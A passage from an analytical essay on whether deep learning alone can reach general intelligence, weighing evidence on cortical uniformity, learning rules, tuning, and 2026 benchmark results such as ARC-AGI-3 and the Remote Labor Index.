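The critical commenter on Cannell's essay objected that rewired regions never work as well as the originals, and that the brain might have learned to route the new signals to the original regions, which were still present. Cannell replied that researchers had measured activity in the repurposed regions, with electrodes in the ferrets and with brain scans in blind people who find their way by listening to echoes. The electrode recordings are a good answer to the rerouting objection for the ferrets, since neurons in the auditory cortex itself had become selective for angles. Brain scans are weaker evidence, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

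Tamar Makin and John Krakauer raise a different problem in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They reviewed classic studies of remapping, including work on amputees and blind people, and argued that none shows a region taking on a truly new function. In their view, injury or altered input strengthens connections and abilities the region already had, and its inborn structure limits what it can do even early in life. In the ferrets, for example, the auditory cortex might already have had circuits for detecting a rising pitch. Such circuits compare neighbouring frequencies at successive moments, much as detecting a moving edge involves comparing neighbouring points in the visual field.

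If Makin and Krakauer are right, the ferret experiments do not show that cortical tissue can learn any task. But a circuit that serves hearing and also works for sight performs a computation that both senses use, which is still a limited form of what Mountcastle proposed.

Another commenter noticed that all of Cannell's examples replaced one sense with another, and asked whether anyone had seen a region switch to a drastically different purpose, such as motor cortex processing sensory input. Cannell vaguely remembered something like that but could not name a case. He also acknowledged that some motor cortex has larger cells in its output layer. We can therefore infer little about planning or language from the rewiring evidence.

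The critical commenter's other main objection was that the layout of the cortex hardly varies between people. If engineers train a network several times from different random weights, its neurons divide up the work differently each time, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's output. The commenter argued that a general-purpose cortex should likewise assign its tasks to different places in different people.

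Cannell answered that neurons in a brain are not interchangeable, because long connections take up space and slow signals. The visual cortex is visual because visual signals arrive there, and the regions that use its output develop nearby. This explains the positions of the first sensory regions well, but it is less convincing for language, which depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people even though the two hemispheres look much alike. The fibres that carry sensory signals must also reach the same places in everyone to begin with, so some of the wiring has to be innate.

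Cannell acknowledged that the brain is "certainly not a pure" universal learner, and attributed inborn skills, such as a newborn horse's ability to walk, largely to the brainstem. His claim of a general learner applies mainly to the neocortex and a few connected structures, and he expected different parts of the brain to have different learning rules.

### Marcus's case for many computations

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) asked whether the search for a single cortical circuit was misguided. After nearly four decades, neuroscientists did not agree that such a circuit existed, and there was little evidence that a uniform design could account for language or abstract thought.

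Marcus argued in his talk that a simple repeated circuit would not explain the brain's diversity. The brain may have 700 or 800 types of neuron, and a single connection can involve hundreds of different proteins. Evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copies, so he expected the cortex to contain many variations of the same basic structure. He proposed instead an array of blocks that can each perform several operations and are configured differently in each region.

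Much of this diversity is compatible with a single learning method because, as Marcus recognised, a complicated circuit can still be the same everywhere. His stronger argument is about what simple networks fail to learn. He described a network trained to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. Even numbers end in 0, so the last input is always 0. In a fully connected layer, the training step for a weight is proportional to its input, so the weights leading from that last digit never change. The last output learns to always give 0. When shown 0111 (7), the network outputs 0110 (6), whereas a person who had seen a few examples would copy the final 1.

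Marcus says that adding layers does not help. Sharing weights does help, because one small filter that handles every digit learns to copy from the other positions and applies the same rule to the last one. Marcus is therefore right that the network needs some built-in structure, but that structure can be the same throughout the network rather than a separate module for each task.

Marcus and colleagues also wrote that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and natural language understanding. That was a fair description in 2014, but large language models, which repeat nearly the same transformer layer dozens of times, now do both. Their success removes a reason for thinking that a uniform design could never produce language, though it does not show that the cortex is uniform.

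### Byrnes's regional settings

In *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, disagreed with Marcus and colleagues and defended the view that the cortex is nearly uniform. He proposed that it uses one learning algorithm, but that regions differ in something like hyperparameters, such as the density of certain neurons, and that the genome supplies a rough wiring diagram, which learning then refines. He guessed that visual cortex connected to motor nerves could control movement, but not quite as well as motor cortex does.

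Marcus and colleagues had listed ten computations that they considered fundamentally different, and Byrnes tried to explain each with his single algorithm. He proposed that the cortex builds many small models that predict when other models, or signals from outside the cortex, will be active. Compatible models can combine. For example, the cortex understands the sentence "You jump" by combining a model for "you" that predicts a noun, a model for "jump" that predicts a verb, and a model that predicts that a noun followed by a verb forms a sentence. Working memory might simply be models that fade slowly after use. He explained decisions using the basal ganglia, a group of structures outside the neocortex that learn which patterns of cortical activity lead to reward.

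These explanations are untested sketches, and Byrnes admitted that he had not looked into several of them in any depth. He later added a warning that he had written the post early in his self-education in neuroscience, that it contained "a number of mistakes and confusions", and that he was keeping it online only for historical interest. The post is still useful as a clear statement of the regional-settings view, but it is weak evidence for it.

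Byrnes and Marcus may also disagree less than they seem to. Marcus's differently configured blocks could be described as one design with different settings. In artificial networks, too, changing a setting can change the computation. If an engineer widens a convolutional filter until it covers the whole input, the layer becomes fully connected. To settle the disagreement, neuroscientists would need to know what the settings are and how much they affect what a region can learn.

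### O'Reilly's proposed learning rule

The idea of a single cortical algorithm is harder to believe because no one has identified the algorithm. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss changes with each weight. The critical commenter objected in 2015 that there was no clear evidence of anything similar in the brain. Cannell agreed that backpropagation was biologically implausible and favoured a related method called target propagation, but admitted that testing it might take decades.

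The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly now argues for a different candidate in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), which describes a cycle of about 200 milliseconds. For roughly the first half, activity in the cortex represents a prediction of what will happen next. A burst of strong signals through the thalamus then brings in what actually happened. Connections run in both directions between regions, so the correction spreads through the network. Each connection adjusts according to the difference in activity between the two halves, which approximates the slope that backpropagation would calculate. Target propagation needs separate pathways for the two kinds of signal, which O'Reilly considers unlikely in such densely interconnected tissue.

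A connection could measure the difference by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one. O'Reilly suggests that two competing enzymes do this. He cites a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, who stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation at 25 or 50 pulses a second in each half of the cycle. The averages in the table are invented for illustration. The fast one gives the second half 90% of the weight, and the slow one 50%. The last column shows what Jang and colleagues found.

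| Rate in first half, then second | Fast average | Slow average | Difference | Measured effect on the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 47.5 | 37.5 | +10 | Stronger |
| 50, then 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 | −10 | Weaker |
| 25 throughout | 25 | 25 | 0 | No net change |
| 50 throughout | 50 | 50 | 0 | No net change |

The last row is the most informative because it conflicts with the older Hebbian theory, which holds that connections strengthen when the neurons on both sides are highly active together. Constant stimulation at 50 pulses a second produced the most activity but had no net effect.

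The experiment supports the rule for the connections Jang and colleagues tested, but not for every region of a living brain. O'Reilly describes evidence for another, faster kind of learning in the output neurons of the neocortex and of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. He also requires any theory of the cortex to approximate a method known to scale to human-level intelligence, and says that only backpropagation qualifies. Unlike the measurements on neurons, this reasoning starts from the success of artificial networks, so it would be circular to use it as independent evidence that backpropagation is enough for general intelligence.

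### A network for speech and music

Even if all brain regions learn by the same rule, a brain might do better with separate regions for different tasks. In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior* (2018), Alexander Kell and colleagues examined this by training convolutional networks to identify spoken words and musical genres, and varying how many layers the two tasks shared before the network split into separate branches.

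The speech and music tasks could share the early layers without losing accuracy, but performance fell when they shared too many later ones. The best network therefore had a shared first stage followed by separate pathways for speech and music. It did both tasks about as well as human listeners. It was also better than a standard model at predicting brain scans of people listening to sounds. Its middle layers best matched the primary auditory cortex, and its later layers best matched the regions beyond it.

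Both branches learned by gradient descent, so specialised pathways can be useful without specialised learning methods. This weakens the inference that separate brain regions use separate learning algorithms. The result also gives P3 some support, because two tasks in a single modality interfered with each other. But splitting a network adds weights unless the engineer makes the branches narrower. Interference also often shrinks as networks grow, so a larger network might do best with a later split or none.

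### Evolution as the tuner

The regional-settings view fits the evidence best. The ferret experiments count against fixed circuits for each sense, and the known differences between regions count against identical circuits. There is much less evidence from outside the sensory regions.

On this view, evolution tuned the brain much as engineers tune a network, except that it selected for survival and reproduction and each trial lasted a lifetime. People are generally intelligent even though they did not choose their brains' settings. Needing outside tuning therefore can't by itself disqualify a system from general intelligence, which is a problem for P4.

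Evolution also did not retune the brain for each new task. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a reading region from scratch, and nobody's genes were selected for driving. People learn to read and drive with settings that evolved for other purposes. This is evidence against the part of P2 that requires fresh tuning for every task, and it resembles DreamerV3's use of one configuration for more than 150 tasks. But reading relies on vision and language, so people may be able to learn it because it suits abilities that evolution had already tuned.

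Evolution adjusted nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, producing innate wiring, reward systems and reflexes as well as a learning rule, so the brain is not an example of general intelligence without tuning. Cannell's view that the ideal amount of prior knowledge is "just a little" may be true when measured in bits, but finding even a small number of bits can take a very long search.

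## Whether deep learning alone reaches general intelligence

Experts tune neural networks, but evolution also tuned the brain, so the tuning cannot by itself establish C, the conclusion that deep learning alone will not reach general intelligence. The argument still depends on P4, the premise that for each task people supply something the learning method lacks. It also requires fixed definitions of "alone" and "general intelligence", because whether C holds depends on both.

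### Three meanings of "alone"

Some people use "deep learning alone" to mean a network with no task-specific structure. A plain transformer comes close, although engineers still design the front ends that turn images and sound into tokens. This meaning fits the LessWrong commenter best, because the commenter expected progress to come from new architectures with knowledge of the problem built into them.

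"Alone" can also mean without any human choice of settings. This strict reading rules out every neural network so far, because somebody had to choose at least a starting design and a loss function. Under a milder reading, people can make these choices once but not again for each task.

Others mean the bare network, without tools, search or external memory, but the line between the network and these additions is blurred. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of sequential calculations in a single pass. Language models get around this by writing intermediate results as text and reading them back as part of their input. Most people would count that text as the network's own work, but if a program saved it in a file and fed it back the next day, the file would look like external memory. Cannell and the commenter had much the same disagreement about the neural Turing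 machine.

### Breadth and efficiency

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how well a system performs, compared with people, on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They call a system "emerging" AGI if it does about as well as an unskilled person, and they put the 2023 version of ChatGPT in this class. A "competent" system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. OpenAI's charter (2018) sets a higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

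François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, rejected performance as the standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With enough training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can reach almost any level of skill at one task, as they did with chess programs, without producing a system that learns anything else well. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Without some weighting terms, the score for one task is

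skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average score over a range of tasks. To take invented numbers, suppose two programs become equally good at the same new game. One starts with 10 units of built-in knowledge and needs 10 units of practice, while the other starts with 1 and needs 99. The first scores five times as high, because it used 20 units in all and the other used 100. Knowledge that an expert builds in therefore lowers a score but does not reduce it to zero, which turns P4 from a yes-or-no question into a matter of degree.

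Chollet's test puzzles grew into a series of benchmarks run by the ARC Prize foundation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt says the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The table shows what becomes of C under each combination.

| "Alone" means without | Unskilled person's level on many tasks | Better than people at most paid work | Learns any skill as efficiently as people |
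|---|---|---|---|
| structure for particular tasks | False | Undecided | Undecided |
| new human settings for each task | False | Undecided | Undecided |
| any human choice of settings | True | True | True |
| tools, search or external memory | False | Almost certainly true | Undecided |

C is false in every row of the first column except the third, because a text transformer with one set of weights and no tools had already reached that level by 2023, according to Morris and colleagues. C is trivially true in the third row, because that row would disqualify anything people design. The "almost certainly true" entry is not much more informative, because most paid work involves files, software or other equipment, and people can't do it with their brains alone either.

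### Tuning once and tuning for every task

Let F be the hours of expert work that go into a system once, and c the hours that each new task adds. For n tasks, the experts spend

F + c × n

hours. With invented values of 100,000 for F and 10 for c, a million tasks take 10.1 million hours. If c is zero, they take 100,000. P4 is a claim about c. A large F makes a system expensive to invent, but the system can still learn new things without its inventors, as people do without evolution's further help.

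Many tasks now require almost no work to adapt a network to them. DreamerV3 used the same hyperparameters across more than 150 tasks, and people usually give a language model a new task just by describing it in words. New kinds of data are an exception because they still need a front end that converts them into a form the network can process.

A defender of P4 might object that F conceals work on particular tasks, because developers train language models on enormous numbers of tasks, and experts choose many of the examples and rewards. The objection is fair. A task that appeared in training isn't new, so a system has to be tested on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

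P4 is harder to defend when the tuner is itself a trained network, such as the code-editing agent that Ferreira and colleagues tested. When one trained network picks the settings for another, the whole system is still deep learning. People tuned the tuner, but if it then serves thousands of tasks, their work belongs in F. A defender of P4 would have to show that the tuner needs new human help whenever the tasks change.

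### What people still choose

The best defence of P4 is that, although programs can set the learning rate and the number of layers, people still make the larger decisions about the data, the objective, and the space of designs that a program may search. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, listed programs that already searched for hyperparameters and architectures, but noted that such automation "requires human definition of search spaces". He expected new search spaces, new kinds of architecture and the construction of tasks to depend on human insight for some time.

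The choice of data matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the improvement in data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing, while the improvement in recipes (architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters) helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to store poor text along with good, and that better designs helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

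These results only partly support the defence. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For later collections, engineers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model, so they were already using a network for part of the selection. Patel and Han also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could have found many of these improvements by training on different data and measuring the result.

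A related question is whether recent progress came from better methods or bigger training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to his colleague Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This supports the defence, because somebody had to think of the better algorithms, so people contributed more than the money for computers. But McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training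 runs barely grow.

Progress sped up in 2026 by at least one measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all scored on the same held-out text from the company's own code. The logarithm of the perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The curve isn't enough to tell whether larger runs, better data or better algorithms caused the change, or whether people or programs came up with the improvements. It also covers only the first stage of training, on text. Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

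Most of these contributions, such as a better algorithm or a cleaner text collection, improve a model at thousands of tasks at once, so they add to F and are not what P4 describes. The defence therefore replaces P4 with the premise that deep learning cannot produce the next general improvement without people. C would follow from that premise only if AI systems built from deep networks could never take over people's research work.

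Drexler argued that they will, because advances in AI will allow the automation of all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. As a reply to C, this assumes what it needs to prove, since anyone who doubts that deep learning can reach general intelligence also doubts that it can automate every human task. METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic is better evidence because it is based on what happened, though it shows AI helping human researchers rather than replacing them.

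### Reasoning and programs

Critics in the 2010s mostly argued from what networks could not do. Chollet made an early version of this argument in *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017). He wrote that a deep network is a chain of smooth geometric transformations that maps points in one space to points in another. It can learn such a mapping if it has examples that densely cover the input space, but it fails on inputs that differ even slightly from them. He called this "local generalization" and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who handle situations they have never met by reasoning about abstract models. In his example, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the Moon, whereas engineers can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

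He concluded that anything that requires reasoning, such as programming or applying the scientific method, was out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw ...". For example, he thought a network could not learn to turn a product manager's description of a piece of software into code, even from millions of matched examples.

That prediction was wrong. Language models now write and revise large programs from descriptions, and in 2026 they began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about covering a network of points and lines with closed loops so that every line lies on exactly two. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also found with AI. These conjectures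 had no known proofs, so nobody could have given the models a dense sample of them.

Chollet's explanation has held up better than his prediction. He suggested that abstract models should take the form of computer programs, and the strongest systems do reason in written steps, often by writing code and running it. He did not foresee that a network trained by gradient descent would learn to write the programs itself.

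Gary Marcus, whose case against a uniform cortex appeared above, criticized deep learning more broadly in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He listed ten problems, including that deep learning needs too much data, transfers poorly to changed conditions, can't easily use knowledge that people already have, and doesn't reliably distinguish causes from correlations. As an example of poor transfer, he cited an Atari agent that had mastered *Breakout* but failed when experimenters moved the paddle to a different height. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but supplement it, above all with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he counted language models that use a code interpreter as the hybrids he had recommended.

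Whether they vindicate him depends on what "alone" means. An interpreter is a tool outside the network, so his case supports C if "alone" excludes tools. But the interpreter is the same for every task, and the network, rather than a person, writes the rules for each new problem into it. His example therefore doesn't support the commenter's forecast of hard-wired architectures for each problem.

Hand-written symbolic systems can still be useful where computing is scarce. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain coloured-grid puzzles. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's benchmarks still in use, taking about 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous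 year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner in December 2026 reached 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, comes closer than any puzzle set to the test P4 calls for. An agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. People who had never seen the games supplied the baseline, and an agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than they needed. The designers limited the games to basic knowledge that everyone has, so that knowing a language or school subjects would not help.

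The best verified score on games withheld from the public was 0.51% at the launch and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%. Both figures are for the same weights, and the gap comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other one preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it grows too long. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

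| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model could keep its reasoning, using more reasoning on each move made almost no difference. OpenAI had noticed the same thing in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled once the company turned on the two corresponding settings.

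If "alone" excludes external memory, these results count in favour of C, since the network did much worse with a poorer memory. One could also argue the reverse, because the network itself produced the preserved reasoning, and the standard harness discards most of it, which is like wiping a person's short-term memory between moves. On either reading, the memory holds nothing about any particular game, so it is not the task-specific knowledge that P4 requires.

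Schema, the harness built by Zeng and colleagues, contains more human guidance. It directs a model to identify the objects on the screen, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema and unchanged weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games. Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and the researchers kept the better result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the same games without Schema. In July, people were still supplying this method, but by September ARC Prize had observed Astra doing something similar unprompted. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Contrary to P4, a network could now learn a skill that people had previously added from outside. However, OpenAI may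 have trained Astra with this kind of puzzle in mind, which would weaken the example.

Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By that measure it learns these games as efficiently as people do, but Chollet's formula also divides by earlier experience, and Astra had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. It is hard to say how much of that text is relevant to a wordless grid game. People also come to the games with years of practice at seeing objects and pursuing goals.

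### Many modules or many services

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that there is a single general ability to find. In *Limits on Generality* (2014), he argued that brains are smart mainly because they contain "many powerful not-fully-general modules" and use many of them for each task. If so, building an intelligent machine would take a long series of separate advances. The obvious reply is that learning can produce modules. In a mixture-of-experts network, experts come to specialise in text or images without anyone assigning them, and the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets came to process sight.

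Hanson's view is more accurate as a description of engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games using an open language model on a single graphics card. The model's weights stay fixed during the games. The agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. To fit a model with 176 billion weights onto the card, Frieder removed some of its experts, stored the rest at three bits per weight, and retrained the model to make up for the damage. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. People made all of these choices, but the same ones apply to every game.

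Drexler thought general intelligence need not be in a single system. He pictured a growing range of specialised services, such as translation or engineering design, along with services that coordinate them and others that develop new ones. Together, these services could do anything a general agent could, even if each were narrow. He also distinguished the ability to learn from competence. A perfectly general learning algorithm can in principle learn any skill, but it is not guaranteed to learn any particular one because time, data and computing are limited.

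On this picture, P3 could be entirely true and C still false. If deep networks provide the services, and another deep network trains a new one whenever one is needed, deep learning has produced general intelligence even though no single network has it. Drexler expected companies to find specialised services easier to test and control, and Google's long list of separate models is consistent with that. The broad language models of 2026 fit this expectation less well, since one model now writes code, proves theorems and plays unfamiliar games.

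### Sutton and the limits of human data

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument on the other side in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He saw the same pattern in seventy years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built in their knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while and then held them back, until a general method with far more computing overtook them. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself. This is an argument against P1 and P4, but not quite for deep learning "alone", because Sutton named both search and learning as methods that scale with computing.

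Sutton does not see the success of language models as confirmation of his essay, although many people took it that way. According to the reporter 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"), he said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that language models reproduce what people already know and cannot discover anything new. He argued that they learn to behave as people would, have no goals, and receive no reward by which to judge their own behaviour, and that good human data is running out. Two days later, according to 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he repeated the bitter lesson and presented OaK, a design for an agent that sets its own subproblems and learns a skill for solving each. He conceded that nobody can build it yet and thought AGI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

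Sutton's objection is a stronger version of P4 than the commenter's. On his account, people supply nearly everything the model knows. But two parts of the objection no longer fit the evidence. The proofs of 2026 were new knowledge by any ordinary standard. Current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so the claim that they have no reward applies only to the first stage of training.

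Sutton's argument is stronger on what happens after training. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, and anything it learns during a game or a project is kept only in notes. Sutton thinks learning that stops is hardly learning. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed, his former student, argued that the world is far too complex for any fixed approximation to stay good. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this because its games are short enough for notes to suffice. A job that takes years to learn would be a better test.

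Sutton is still not an ally of C, because he accepts deep networks and rejects one way of training them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. Oak Lab, the company he founded with Javed, wants that system to have a trillion weights. The lab's remedy for catastrophic forgetting is continual backpropagation, which is ordinary network training that keeps resetting a few little-used neurons.

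Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence and that systems should learn models of the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company. In an interview, 金's *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), Sutton counted that company among those turning to learning from experience. LeCun's preferred systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so he too could be right about language models while C is false.

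Researchers as a group have been sceptical. In a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey question is narrower than C, because both Sutton and LeCun could answer "unlikely" and still expect some form of deep learning to succeed. The answers also predate the results of 2026, and several things that respondents might have thought impossible have since happened.

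### Paid work

EconoTimes observed in an October 2026 report on Astra that the puzzle scores do not establish whether Astra meets OpenAI's economic definition of general intelligence. It also noted that OpenAI had released no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something close to that standard. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as the paid professional's work. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

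GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but it matched a professional on only about a fifth of ordinary projects. It therefore seems much closer to general intelligence when judged by efficiency than when judged by paid work. No published system has met the paid-work standard, since even 41.3% falls short of "most", and the index covers only work that someone can deliver over the internet.

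The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months shows no sign of a ceiling, though it doesn't rule one out. The remaining failures also don't show that deep learning lacks something essential. An agent may produce a bad animation because it judges motion poorly, loses track of the client's instructions over a long job, or has to use software that is easier for people to use than for programs. More training might fix the first problem and a better memory the second, but the third has little to do with the network.
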